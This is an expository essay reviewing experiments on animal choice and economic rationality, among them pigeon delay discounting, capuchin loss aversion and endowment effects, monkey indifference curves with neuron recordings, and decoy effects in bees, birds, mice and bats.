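In 1974, George Ainslie separated the restriction from the reward more clearly. Pecking a key brought a small amount of food immediately, and leaving it alone brought a larger amount later. Most of the pigeons pecked the key on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie then lit a key of another colour earlier in the trial, and pecking it prevented the immediate option from appearing. Three of ten pigeons consistently pecked this earlier key. They stopped when doing so no longer removed the immediate option,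 so they were not simply pecking whatever was lit. In *Annotated Bibliography*, Ainslie concedes that only a minority learned the response but calls their learning robust.

Ainslie's pigeons had to hold back from pecking to get the larger reward, so their failures might reflect a pecking reflex as much as a preference for early food. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams found that pigeons keep pecking a lit key associated with food even when each peck cancels the food.

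In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) avoided the problem by requiring a peck for either reward. Six pigeons, kept at 80 per cent of their normal weight, chose between a green key that gave 2 seconds of grain after a delay D and a white key that gave 4 seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did. The experimenters varied D from 0.01 to 12 seconds, with about 45 sessions at each setting, and the experiment took 11 months.

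All six birds preferred the smaller reward when it was immediate, and all six switched to the larger one at some value of D up to 8 seconds. When the experimenters brought D back down, four birds returned to the small reward on virtually every trial, while the other two kept choosing the large one every time. The order of the delays does not explain this, because one of these two had met them in increasing order and the other had gone straight to 12 seconds and worked down. The experiment itself seems to have changed these two birds, as happened with the rats whose drinking did not return to baseline when old prices came back. Each condition also lasted for weeks, so the experiment shows that distance in time affects choice, but not that a bird's preference reverses as one particular reward approaches.

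Choosing early can help pigeons even when the experimenter imposes it. Zentall and colleagues gave eight pigeons a task in which pecking one colour brought two helpings of grain, one after the other, and pecking the other colour brought one. Four birds had to choose 20 seconds before the first helping. By the end of training they picked the better colour 86 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the four birds that got the first helping straight after choosing. The second helping came a few seconds after the first. The researchers estimated that, counting from the choice, the wait for the second helping was about four times the wait for the first when the first came at once, but about 24 seconds compared with 21 when the birds had to choose early.

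### Measuring the curve

Reversals rule out exponential discounting but do not establish the hyperbolic formula. James Mazur tested the formula by finding pairs of delayed rewards that a pigeon likes equally. In his adjusting-delay procedure, which Kalenscher and colleagues (2006) describe, the bird chooses between a standard reward, with a fixed amount and delay, and another whose delay varies. The experimenter lengthens this delay if the bird keeps choosing the adjustable reward and shortens it if the bird keeps choosing the standard, until the bird has no preference.

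At that point the two values are equal. If the standard is A₁ units after D₁ seconds and the adjustable reward is A₂ units after D₂ seconds, the hyperbolic formula gives

D₂ = (A₂/A₁)D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

Plotted against the standard delay, the adjusted delay should therefore follow a straight line whose slope is the ratio of the amounts. With an exponential curve, the adjusted delay would always exceed the standard one by the same number of seconds, giving a slope of 1. The two animals from the first table, choosing between 2 units and an adjustable 4 units, would settle as follows:

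| Delay of the 2 units | Hyperbolic: delay of the 4 units | Exponential: delay of the 4 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1 second | 3.1 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 11 seconds | 8.1 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 21 seconds | 13.1 seconds |

In 1987 Mazur reported lines for pigeons with slopes greater than 1 and intercepts above zero. These results count against both exponential discounting, which predicts a slope of 1, and simple inverse proportion, which predicts a line through the origin. The intercept also gives an estimate of k.

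Pigeons' discount curves can be extremely steep. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate from a standard experiment that the first second of delay reduced the value of food by 75 per cent, which corresponds to k = 3. It also cites a review of three experiments in which pigeons chose a later reward three times as large as the earlier one only 3 per cent of the time, and rats only 20 per cent.

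### The wait after the food

Animals that discount this steeply would throw away much of the food they could get. Another possibility is that they want as much food per minute as possible but misjudge how long each choice takes. The hyperbolic formula itself allows this reading, because

A/(1 + kD) = (1/k) · A/(1/k + D)

The factor 1/k in front is the same for every option, so it does not affect how the animal ranks them. The rest is the amount of food divided by the sum of the wait and 1/k seconds. An animal that maximizes its rate of intake, but counts only the wait and an additional 1/k seconds as time, will therefore make exactly the same choices as a hyperbolic discounter.

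In most of these experiments, the wait for food is a small part of the trial. Researchers add a delay after the smaller reward so that both choices take equally long, as Ainslie and Herrnstein did with their 60-second trials. Choosing the larger reward then always gives more food per session. A bird that ignored most of the delay after eating would still take the small reward when it was immediate and the large one when both were far off, even if it had no preference for early food as such.

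Several findings support this account. *Computerized Intertemporal Choice Task in Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) With/Without Postreward Delay* (Sato, Sakai and Hirata, 2021) reviews work on starlings, blue jays and tamarins whose choices fit the amount of food per unit of time spent waiting for it and ignored the wait afterwards. Pigeons and rats respond to the later wait, but much less than to the amount of food or the delay before it. The most direct evidence comes from rhesus monkeys, which chose the larger reward more often when experimenters marked the wait after the reward with an explicit cue. Without the cue they underestimated that wait, so at least some of their apparent impatience was a mistake about the task.

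Sato and colleagues tested four chimpanzees with and without the wait after the food. Red squares on a touchscreen showed how many pellets each option gave, and the height of the squares showed the delay. The chimpanzees preferred the larger reward when the wait made all trials equally long. When the experimenters removed the wait, taking a small reward quickly could bring the next trial sooner, and two of the four switched to smaller rewards and got more food per minute. Those two seem to have tracked their rate of intake, but the researchers caution that the method had limitations.

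But intake rate does not explain everything. In *Are capuchin monkeys (Sapajus spp.) sensitive to lost opportunities?*, Addessi, Tierno and colleagues gave ten capuchins a choice between a small amount of peanut after 2 seconds and six pieces after 80 seconds, with a 20-second interval before the next trial. In one condition, a monkey that chose the six pieces had to wait for them before choosing again. In the other two, it could make further choices during the wait.

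| Condition | Smaller reward | Pieces per second if it always chooses the smaller | Pieces per second if it always chooses the larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must wait | 1 piece | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Can choose again | 1 piece | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Can choose again | 3 pieces | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The monkeys chose the six pieces least often when they had to wait, and most often when they could choose again and the alternative was a single piece. In the first and last rows, the larger reward has the same advantage, 1.2 to 1, yet the monkeys chose it more often when they were free to do something else during the delay. The time before the food does not explain this either, since on that measure the larger reward compared less favorably with three pieces than with one. The capuchins preferred the smaller reward in all three conditions, even when the larger one offered 3.6 times as much food per second, so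 they were sensitive to their rate of intake but did not maximize it.

*Effects of intertrial reinforcers on self-control choice* (Mazur, 1994) offers a way to combine the two accounts. Extra food between trials strengthened the preference for a smaller, more immediate reward, and the effect was larger when the food came every 15 seconds on average than every 90. The results fitted a model in which any event after a choice influences that choice, with a weight that falls hyperbolically with the delay. On this model, the animal gives some weight to what happens after it eats, but only a little because it comes later.

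The timing of the meal also matters when researchers compare animals with people. Human volunteers usually earn points that they exchange for money after the session, so earning points sooner doesn't get them the money sooner. In 1996, Jackson and Hackenberg gave pigeons a similar arrangement, using small lights as tokens that the birds could exchange for grain. The birds could have one token immediately or three after 6 seconds. When the exchange came at the same time either way, four of six consistently chose three. In a further test, three birds all preferred the larger number when the exchange times were equal, switched to the smaller when it brought the exchange sooner, and switched back when the times were equal again. Differences in delay can also be mistaken for other preferences, and critics have proposed that such a difference explains capuchins' apparent loss aversion, their tendency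 to give losses more weight than gains.

### What does the pigeon prefer?

If some of the reversals do come from the pigeon's values and not from a mistake about the task, whether the bird is inconsistent depends on how we describe its options. If grain now and grain in ten seconds are different goods, the bird has a consistent preference for getting food soon, and one formula with a fixed k ranks all its options. If we instead identify each reward by the moment it arrives, the bird prefers the larger one when both are far off and the smaller one when it is imminent, so its preference changes. The experimenter cannot use the weak axiom to choose between these descriptions, because applying it requires first deciding what counts as the same option. A keeper who wanted to give the pigeon whichever reward it preferred would have to decide how far in advance to offer the choice.

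Ainslie describes the reversal as a conflict between lasting "interests" within one animal, each built up around a particular goal. Kurth-Nelson and Redish model this idea as many learning processes that run in parallel, each discounting exponentially at its own rate. No single process would reverse its preference, but their average does. If the fraction of value remaining after each second is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the processes, the average value of one unit after D seconds is exactly 1/(1 + D), the hyperbola in the first table. The same choices can therefore come from one hyperbolic valuation or from the average of many exponential ones.

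In *Commitment using punishment* (1996), pigeons could choose an option that meant they would be punished if they later took the smaller reward. They often chose it, yet occasionally took the smaller reward anyway and were punished. A bird with a single preference that shifts as food gets closer could also behave this way if the punishment were slightly too weak to deter it, so these lapses don't necessarily show a conflict within the bird.

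Changing how a choice looks without changing its outcomes gives better evidence for separate influences. Zentall and colleagues cite an experiment in which chimpanzees had to point to the smaller of two amounts of food to receive the larger. They did so about 30 per cent of the time when the food was visible and 66 per cent when numerals replaced it. If a single valuation of the outcomes controlled their choices, the numerals should have made no difference, so the sight of food seems to have a separate influence. However, this experiment involved amounts rather than delays, and pigeons may reverse their preferences for other reasons.

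A more sceptical view is that the animal has no preference between the two rewards independent of the circumstances in which it chooses, such as how hungry it is. In *Hungry pigeons prefer sooner rare food over later likely food*, hungry birds preferred an option that shortened the wait for food over one that made food more likely, even though the second offered more food on average. When they were less hungry, they had no preference.

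Rats in *Building blocks of self-control* (2003) also chose larger, later rewards more often when one choice settled a whole series. The hyperbolic formula can produce this effect. With k = 1, two units now are worth 2.0, more than the 1.82 for four units in 1.2 seconds. But if one choice fixes three such rewards ten seconds apart, the larger ones are worth more in total, 2.33 compared with 2.28. We therefore can't say which reward the rat prefers without saying how many rewards the choice settles. Still, a formula can partly predict these changes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that only habit lasts from one choice to the next.

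Precommitment looks like the best evidence of a lasting preference, since the animal acts against a choice it has not yet made. People who put money into an account with withdrawal penalties usually know that they would otherwise spend it. Kurth-Nelson and Redish show that a simulated learner can precommit without knowing what it would otherwise choose. Because it discounts hyperbolically, it values the path to the larger reward more highly at the earlier point, and ordinary reinforcement teaches it to take that path. They leave open how far real precommitment depends on insight.

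Ainslie's three birds fit this simpler account. They learned to peck early, and the control condition shows that this response depended on its effect. They would not have learned it if the larger reward had been worth no more to them that far in advance, so the pecks are evidence that the birds preferred more grain some seconds ahead of time, but not that they wished to restrain themselves. An experimenter could test for such a wish by teaching a bird in a separate task that pecking a new key removes whatever option comes next, and then lighting that key before the tempting choice for the first time. If the bird pecked it at once, before the larger reward had ever followed that peck, it would be using what it knew about its own later choice.

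## Monkeys that trade tokens and choose between bundles

Most of the animals in the experiments so far got food by pressing, pecking or waiting. Capuchins, small monkeys from South America, can instead trade tokens for food, which lets an experimenter show a monkey one amount of food and deliver another, or give it the food first and then offer a swap. If the monkey cares only about what it eats, neither change should affect its choices.

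### A market with two traders

Chen, Lakshminarayanan and Santos (2006), in *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?*, taught capuchins at Yale to exchange inch-wide aluminium discs for food. A monkey entered a small chamber alone and received 12 discs. Two experimenters stood on opposite sides, each showing a dish of food in one hand and holding out the other, empty hand. The monkey put a disc in the hand of the trader it chose and got food from that trader's dish. The traders wore different colours and swapped sides after every trade, so a monkey that preferred one of them had to follow that person back and forth. The monkeys had plenty of fruit and monkey chow outside the experiment, so they were trading for treats, not out of hunger.

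Three monkeys first bought apple and a second food at one disc per piece. Once they had divided their discs in nearly the same way for five sessions in a row, the experimenters doubled the amount of apple per disc and gave them fewer discs to compensate.

| Monkey | Second food | New budget | Share of discs spent on apple | Pieces of apple per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FL | Gelatin | 10 | 47% → 69% | 5.6 → 13.8 |
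| NN | Grapes | 10 | 42% → 64% | 5.0 → 12.8 |
| AG | Gelatin | 9 | 51% → 50% | 6.1 → 9.0 |

All three satisfied the axioms easily. A budget of 10 was slightly more than FL and NN needed for their old bundles, so they would have violated WARP only by taking 4 or fewer pieces of apple. AG would have violated it only by taking 6 or fewer. AG's choices are less informative because it spent half its discs on each food, as a monkey that ignored prices would have done.

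### Showing one amount and giving another

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point (reference dependence) and give losses more weight than gains (loss aversion). Chen and colleagues tested capuchins for both in three more experiments with five monkeys. AG had become unresponsive, so FL and NN continued with three new animals. Apple was the only food, and where a trader gave "1 or 2" pieces, the two amounts were equally likely.

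| Experiment | Trader who showed 1 piece | Trader who showed 2 pieces | Monkeys' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gave 1 | Gave 1 or 2 | Showed 2: 87% |
| 2 | Gave 1 or 2 | Gave 1 or 2 | Showed 1: 71% |
| 3 | Gave 1 | Gave 1 | Showed 1: 79% |

In the first experiment, the monkeys chose the trader who gave more food on average, even though that trader took a piece away half the time. In the second, both traders gave the same amount on average, but the monkeys preferred the one who sometimes added a piece to the one who sometimes removed a piece. In the third, both traders always gave one piece, and the monkeys avoided the trader who first showed two. Each monkey's preference in each experiment differed from an even split at the 1 per cent level.

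These preferences indicate reference dependence. To get to loss aversion, Chen and colleagues compared the last two experiments. In experiment 2, a monkey had two reasons to choose the trader who showed one piece: it avoided a half chance of a loss and got a half chance of a gain. In experiment 3 it had only one reason, which was to avoid a certain loss. If the preference was stronger in experiment 3, then

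loss > ½ loss + ½ gain

which simplifies to loss > gain. The figures of 79 and 71 per cent fit this inequality.

This comparison is weak evidence for loss aversion. No single monkey's preference was significantly stronger in experiment 3 than in experiment 2 at the 5 per cent level. The pooled difference was significant (p < 0.023), but we get about the same figure by treating 300 trades by five monkeys as 300 independent observations. All five monkeys' preferences moved in the predicted direction, which would happen by chance one time in 32. However, all five did the experiments in the same order. Experiment 1 had taught them to favour the trader who showed two pieces, and if that habit was still wearing off during experiment 2, their preference would have grown by experiment 3 even without loss aversion.

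In *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, Silberberg, Roma and colleagues (2008) accept the result of the price experiment but attribute the monkeys' choices in the other experiments to differences in the delay before the food arrived. They report three experiments with monkeys and people that fit this account. In the original experiment 3, the trader who showed two pieces had to remove one before lowering the dish, while the other could lower it at once. A monkey that dislikes waiting would avoid the slower trader. This delay came with every trade, which could also make the preference stronger than in experiment 2.

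Experiment 2 is harder to explain by delay, at least if the traders altered the dish before lowering it, as Chen and colleagues describe. Suppose altering the dish takes long enough to halve the value of the food. The trader who showed one piece then gave either one piece at once or two pieces late, each worth 1. The trader who showed two gave either two pieces at once, worth 2, or one piece late, worth 0.5, for an average of 1.25. The monkeys should have preferred the second trader, but they preferred the first. Delay could account for their choices only if adding a piece was quick and removing one was much slower. The evidence for reference dependence is therefore better than the evidence for loss aversion, which rests on a comparison that delay could easily distort.

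Later in 2008, the Yale group again described the results as loss aversion, without discussing this criticism. Other work complicates the idea that monkeys simply like bonuses. In *Too Good to Be True*, two rhesus monkeys took more than twice as long to accept a food pellet when they had just seen a marshmallow, which they preferred, but they also reacted negatively to offers that were better than expected. Nioche, Bourgeois-Gironde and Boraud (2019), in *An asymmetry of treatment between lotteries involving gains and losses*, found that two rhesus monkeys, like people, preferred safe options for gains but risky ones for losses.

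Chen and colleagues suggest that loss aversion may be innate, because their capuchins had never traded before and so could not have learned it in a market. They add that closely related species are more likely to have inherited a shared trait than to have evolved it separately. This argument holds only if the capuchins are loss-averse.

### Reluctance to swap

People also tend to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it, which economists call the endowment effect. In a classic test, one group gets coffee mugs, another gets chocolate bars, and a third chooses between the two. People in the first two groups keep what they have far more often than the third group's choices would predict.

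Brosnan, Jones and colleagues adapted this test using peanut butter and frozen juice in *Endowment Effects in Chimpanzees* (2007). According to *What chimpanzees can teach us about economics* (2007), a news report on the study, the chimpanzees split almost evenly between the two foods when they could choose, but nearly 80 per cent of those that started with peanut butter kept it. The effect was far stronger for food than for other objects, such as toys, which the chimpanzees readily swapped.

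A chimpanzee might keep its food only because trading takes effort or time. Lakshminaryanan, Chen and Santos (2008), in *Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys*, tried to rule out this explanation with the five capuchins from the apple experiments. The researchers first found a fruit and a cereal on which each monkey spent its tokens about equally. They then gave each monkey 12 pieces of one food, which it could eat or trade.

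| Food the monkey had | Food on offer | Share traded |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Cereal | 1.7% |
| Cereal | Fruit | 15% |
| Fruit | Cereal and an oat | 5% |
| Cereal | Fruit and an oat | 21.7% |
| Fruit | Marshmallow-filled fruit roll | 93.3% |
| Cereal | Marshmallow-filled fruit roll | 81.7% |
| Almond in its shell | Shelled almond | 23.3% |

The first two rows are consistent with revealed preference theory, because a monkey that is indifferent between fruit and cereal can keep either. The rows with the oat violate it if an oat is worth more to the monkey than the effort of trading. Keeping the fruit implies that fruit is at least as good as cereal plus an oat, less that effort, while keeping the cereal implies that cereal is at least as good as fruit plus an oat, less the same effort. Lakshminaryanan and colleagues had checked that every monkey would trade a token for a single oat, so the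 effort of that trade was worth no more than an oat. But a monkey can only use a token for trading, and it may find it harder to hand over food that it could eat at once.

The almond trials tested whether the monkeys would trade to save time, since cracking a shell takes longer than making a trade. Four of the five monkeys kept nearly all their almonds that were still in the shell, while the fifth traded every one. This is weaker evidence, because the experimenters don't report letting the monkeys choose freely between the two kinds of almond, and capuchins are used to cracking nuts and may not mind the work.

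In *The Limits of Endowment Effects in Great Apes* (2011), Kanngiesser, Santos and colleagues tested 22 chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans with a banana slice and a food pellet, each inside a plastic tube. Only 18 per cent chose the banana over the pellet, yet 64 per cent kept the banana when they already had it. The apes also kept their food 86 per cent of the time when offered an identical item in exchange, so they may have been holding on to good food without comparing it with what was on offer. At the start of the experiment, all the apes would trade a piece of carrot for a banana slice or a pellet, but by the end over a third would not.

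In a second experiment, 23 apes received one of two sticks that they could use to get food. They showed no endowment effect. In the free choice, 16 picked the plastic stick over the wooden one, but only four kept the plastic stick when they were given it. Willingness to trade is therefore a poor measure of preference for tools, as it is for food. A later experiment gave chimpanzees a sponge for soaking up juice and a dipstick for reaching oatmeal. Vanderbilt University's *Chimpanzees Demonstrate 'Endowment Effect' Trait* (2013) reports that they behaved much like people. Perhaps apes are reluctant to part with a tool only when it can soon get them food.

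Some animals may also refuse a trade because they don't understand it. In *Chimpanzee Autarky*, chimpanzees that had learned to exchange tokens had popcorn and were shown grapes, which they liked more. They offered the experimenter many objects from their surroundings but rarely the popcorn. After more training, all of them traded carrot for grapes. This explanation does not fit the capuchins, which readily gave up their food for the fruit roll. The experiments show only that overcoming the capuchins' reluctance took more than an oat and less than a marshmallow treat.

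### Does a higher price make a monkey like food more?

People often say that the same wine tastes better when they believe it costs more. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects*, Catapano, Buttrick and colleagues (2014) tested whether price influences capuchins in a similar way. They let seven monkeys choose freely between blue and orange flavoured ice. They then taught each monkey that a token bought three pieces of one colour but only one of the other, and offered the free choice again. The monkeys' preferences did not change significantly.

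The first experiment used so few monkeys that it could have missed a small effect, and the monkeys might not have noticed the prices. Catapano and colleagues therefore ran further experiments that included a check on whether the monkeys noticed them. The monkeys consistently shifted their purchases towards the cheaper food when prices changed, but the four experiments found no sign that a higher price made them like a food more. In this respect the capuchins resemble the textbook consumer more closely than people do, because demand theory normally assumes that a good's price affects whether buyers can afford it but not how much they enjoy it.

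### Mapping a monkey's indifference

The budget experiments did not settle whether an animal ranks whole bundles or just compares the return on two levers. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, avoided this problem by making each option a complete bundle. Two rhesus monkeys saw two bundles on a touchscreen, each with its own amounts of the same two drinks, and got both drinks from the bundle they touched. The height of a bar showed the amount of each drink.

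The experimenters kept one bundle the same. In the other, they fixed the amount of one drink and varied the amount of the second to find the amount at which the monkey chose each bundle half the time. They called this an indifference point, and a line through several such points an indifference curve. The monkey values all bundles on a curve equally and prefers bundles on a higher curve.

The slope of the curve shows how much of one drink a monkey will give up to get more of another. One monkey gave up about 0.2 millilitres of blackcurrant juice to gain 0.1 of grape, so 0.8 millilitres of blackcurrant was worth about as much to it as 0.6 of blackcurrant with 0.1 of grape. The other monkey needed 0.4 millilitres of water to make up for losing 0.2 of blackcurrant. With lemon juice, yogurt or salt water, the curve sloped upwards, because a monkey would accept more of the unpleasant drink only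 if it also got more blackcurrant. When they had drunk 100 to 175 millilitres of grape juice before a session, both monkeys gave up less blackcurrant for the same amount of grape.

The curves also predicted choices that the experimenters had not used to draw them, which is a stricter test than fitting a curve to choices already made. New indifference points were on average 0.02 to 0.04 millilitres from their predicted positions.

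Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested transitivity with bundles from different curves. The monkeys did not always choose the same way, so the experimenters counted a bundle as preferred if the monkey chose it more than half the time. In the most informative test, bundles on higher curves contained less of one drink, so a monkey could not pass just by looking for more of that drink. Averaged over repeated tests, the monkeys violated transitivity in 0 to 13 per cent of trials. In another test, the better bundle had more of both drinks. The monkeys violated transitivity in at most 6.25 per cent of those trials, but any monkey that wanted more juice would do well on this test.

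The researchers also tested Kenneth Arrow's version of WARP, which applies to menus instead of budgets. If a monkey prefers x when it can choose among x, y and z, it should still prefer x when z is removed. The monkeys passed in 1,438 choices. But x was well above the indifference curve that contained both y and z, so the test was easy.

### What recordings from neurons add

In *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019) repeated the task while recording from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that responds to rewards. A neuron can only fire faster or slower, so to represent the value of a bundle of two drinks, it must combine them. They looked for neurons that responded equally to all bundles on one indifference curve and whose response changed steadily from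 one curve to the next.

Of 391 neurons that responded during choices between two bundles of juice, 152 met these conditions. Some fired more for a better bundle even when it contained less of one of the drinks. A computer program could use the activity of such neurons to predict with over 80 per cent accuracy which of two bundles on different curves the monkey would choose. It did no better than chance for bundles on the same curve.

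The match is partly due to selection, because the researchers kept the neurons that followed the curves and excluded another 57 that responded differently to bundles on the same curve. But they also tested the selected neurons on 396 new bundles, and over 90 per cent of the responses fell within the expected range. They stopped recording when a monkey had drunk enough to change its rate of exchange between the drinks, so the results cover only periods when the monkey's values were stable.

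The most useful recordings may be those from trials in which one bundle contained juice and the other was empty. The monkey took the juice, so its choice could not show how much it valued one mixture compared with another. Yet 139 of 325 neurons still distinguished the bundles in the order of the indifference curves, which suggests that the monkey's brain was valuing the bundles even when it did not need those values to choose. Choices alone can show only that an animal behaves as if it assigns a value to each bundle, while these recordings are evidence that something in the monkey's brain does so.

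These results do not show that the neurons that combine the drinks determine the choice. Each of 144 other neurons followed the amount of just one drink, and their combined activity also followed the indifference curves. The monkey's choice could depend on either group or on activity elsewhere. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activity of the neurons that combine the drinks and see whether the monkey's choices changed in the direction the curves predict.

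The neurons also can't replace choice as the measure of preference, because the researchers used the monkeys' choices to work out what the neurons were responding to. If a neuron fired more for bundle x while the monkey reliably chose bundle y, they would conclude that the neuron did not represent the monkey's preference, not that the monkey was wrong about what it wanted. They would have more reason to question that conclusion if independent evidence showed that the neuron controlled other behaviour, such as how hard the monkey worked for each bundle.

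## Adding an option: transitivity and decoy effects from birds to slime moulds

The monkeys that kept the same favourite when one bundle was removed from the menu faced an easy test. Biologists have made the test harder by offering an animal two options it likes about equally, then adding a worse third option, called a decoy. If the animal gives each option a fixed value, the decoy should not change how the animal ranks the other two.

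### What a new option may change

Animals rarely choose the same option every time, so the rules concern shares of choices. The least demanding is regularity, under which adding an option never raises the share going to an option already on the menu:

P(A | A, B, C) ≤ P(A | A, B)

Here P(A | A, B) is the share of choices that A gets when only A and B are available. The constant-ratio rule is stricter. It requires the new option to take choices from the old ones in proportion to their original shares:

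P(A | A, B, C)/P(B | A, B, C) = P(A | A, B)/P(B | A, B)

This rule follows from a model that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959, in which the chance of choosing an option is its value divided by the total value of all the options. If A is worth 6 and B is worth 4, A gets 60 per cent of the choices. Adding C, worth 2.5, raises the total from 10 to 12.5. A's share falls to 48 per cent and B's to 32, but A still gets 1.5 times as many choices as B.

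Independence from irrelevant alternatives is the broader idea that C should not affect the comparison between A and B. Some papers, such as *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making*, give it the same formula as the constant-ratio rule. A looser version, close to the one the monkeys passed, requires only that an animal that chooses A more often than B still does so when C is present. The table shows four possible results of adding C for an animal that first chooses A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent.

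| A | B | C | Constant ratio | Regularity | Order of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 32% | 20% | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| 55% | 25% | 20% | Broken | Kept | Kept |
| 35% | 38% | 27% | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| 66% | 24% | 10% | Broken | Broken | Kept |

An animal that keeps the ratio of A to B constant also satisfies the other two rules, because the shares of A and B can then only shrink together. An animal can break either regularity or the order rule without breaking the other.

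An animal can break the constant-ratio rule without changing how it values anything. Suppose it chooses A and B equally often, and then C, an exact copy of B, is added. It may still choose A half the time and split the other half evenly between B and C, so that it now chooses A twice as often as B.

*Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (Bateson 2002) describes "random dilution", another way that adding an option can change relative preferences without changing the options' values. Suppose a bird makes half its choices at random, perhaps because it likes a particular key, and divides the other half six to four in favour of A over B. A gets 55 per cent of all choices and B gets 45. If option C is added and gets only a third of the random choices, the shares become 46.7, 36.7 and 16.7 per cent, and the ratio of A's share to B's rises from 1.22 to 1.27. Neither mechanism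 can raise an option's share of all choices. Such a rise, which breaches regularity, is therefore better evidence that an option's value depends on what else is available.

### Bees and jays that choose in a circle

An animal can also be inconsistent when it sees only two options at a time. Suppose flowers A, B, C and D are each a little shallower than the last and hold a little less nectar. A bee that ignores small differences in depth will choose by nectar, taking A over B, B over C and C over D. But A is so much deeper than D that the bee chooses between them by depth and takes D, the shallower flower. Its choices form a cycle because it compares one attribute at a time instead of giving each flower an overall score.

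Sharoni Shafir's *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees* (1994) tested 15 bees on artificial flowers that varied in depth and in the volume of sugar water they delivered. Three bees preferred A to B, B to C and C to D, but D to A, which is evidence that they compared flowers by attribute rather than giving each a fixed value. The other twelve bees' choices fit either method, since comparison by attribute does not always lead to such a cycle.

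In 2001 Tom Waite reported a similar result for gray jays gathering food to store. The jays chose between rewards that differed in size and in how far inside a tube they lay. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) notes that both the jays and the bees violated weak and strong transitivity. Weak transitivity requires that an animal that usually chooses A over B and B over C also usually chooses A over C. Strong transitivity also requires its preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two preferences.

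Shafir, Waite and Smith (2002), in *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, then offered both species a third, relatively unattractive option. Bees and jays shifted towards the original option more similar to the third, and the jays shifted enough to violate regularity. When an animal treats an added option as a copy, the opposite happens, and the added option takes choices mainly from the one it resembles.

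### Hummingbirds and starlings

People often respond to decoys as the jays did, a pattern psychologists call the attraction effect. Bateson and colleagues tested 16 wild rufous hummingbirds in Alberta with three kinds of artificial flower designed to produce this effect.

| Flower | Nectar (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gained (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Competitor | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
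| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy has less nectar than the target and is less sweet. It is sweeter than the competitor but has less nectar. Suppose a bird ranks flowers on each attribute and adds up the ranks. With two flowers, the target is first for sugar and second for volume, the competitor is the reverse, and both score 3. Adding the decoy pushes the competitor to third for sugar, so it scores 4 while the target still scores 3. A bird using this rule should then favour the target.

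The birds fed from a plate of 18 wells, with coloured rings marking the type of flower. Each bird was tested with and without the decoy, and the researchers analysed its last 100 choices in each test. Seven birds broke regularity, but six of them shifted towards the competitor. As a group, the birds preferred the competitor in both tests, and more strongly with the decoy.

The ranking rule therefore fails for hummingbirds, whose preferences changed in the opposite direction to the one it predicts. Random dilution would also strengthen a preference the birds already had, but it cannot explain the breaches of regularity. Chance could explain some of those breaches, because a share based on 100 choices has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The change in the group's preference shows that the simple constant-ratio rule does not describe these birds, but it does not prove that they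 value a flower by comparing it with the others.

The choices of Bateson's starlings fit the standard theory more closely. Eight birds pecked keys that each gave four pellets on average. One key always gave four. The low-variance key gave two or eight, and the high-variance key gave one or ten, with the larger amount coming one time in three. The table shows the median share of the birds' choices that went to each key.

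| Menu | Constant | Low variance | High variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and low variance | 47% | 53% | – |
| Constant and high variance | 53% | – | 47% |
| Low and high variance | – | 60% | 40% |
| All three | 36% | 42% | 19% |

These group figures satisfy both transitivity and regularity, although two individual birds violated regularity. The transitivity test was not very demanding, because only one of the eight birds had a statistically significant preference in all three pairs.

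The birds' relative preferences did change with the options available. The seven birds in this comparison generally favoured their first choice over their second more strongly when all three keys were lit. Bateson points out that random dilution could explain this, but there was no way to check because the side each option was on was not recorded.

Another problem is that the analysis identified each bird's first and second choices from the three-key test. If a bird with no preference happened to split its 90 choices 35, 30 and 25, it would seem to favour its "first choice" in that test. The two-key test wasn't used to identify the first choice, so on average it should show no preference. The method therefore produces some of the reported increase.

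### Mice, bats and lizards

The clearest evidence for consistency comes from mice. Rivalan, Winter and Nachev (2017), in *Principles of Economic Rationality in Mice*, tested 15 mice that lived in groups in cages with four water spouts. The spouts differed only in drop size (6 to 22 microlitres) in one experiment, and only in how often a visit brought a drop (20 to 80 per cent of the time) in the other. The mice made nearly 600 visits in an average session.

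The mice's choices never significantly violated transitivity. The ratio of choices between the two best spouts did not change significantly when the other spouts gave poor rewards instead of none, and every mouse satisfied regularity. But Rivalan and colleagues note that, with one exception, other researchers had found violations only when options differed in more than one way. A mouse that only has to compare drop sizes has no second attribute to trade off, so it cannot form the kind of preference cycle seen in the bees. The experiment shows that mice rank amounts and probabilities reliably, but it does not show that they would have passed the test that the jays failed.

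In *Context-dependent preferences in wild fruit bats*, Hemingway, Aversa and colleagues (2021) tested 18 Jamaican fruit bats on options that were harder to compare, offering them ripe banana and papaya with or without unripe banana. When unripe banana was present, the bats' preference for ripe banana over papaya rose by an average of 20 percentage points. It rose in 11 bats, fell in four and stayed the same in three. Ripe banana's share of all the fruit taken rose from about half to about two thirds, so the pooled choices also break regularity.

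Three bats accounted for about 60 per cent of the average change, and all three had taken the test with unripe banana first. Most bats made fewer than 20 choices in each test, and only two individually showed a significant change. The bats' hunger could also have differed between the tests, and *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* found that starlings' preferences depended on how much they had recently eaten.

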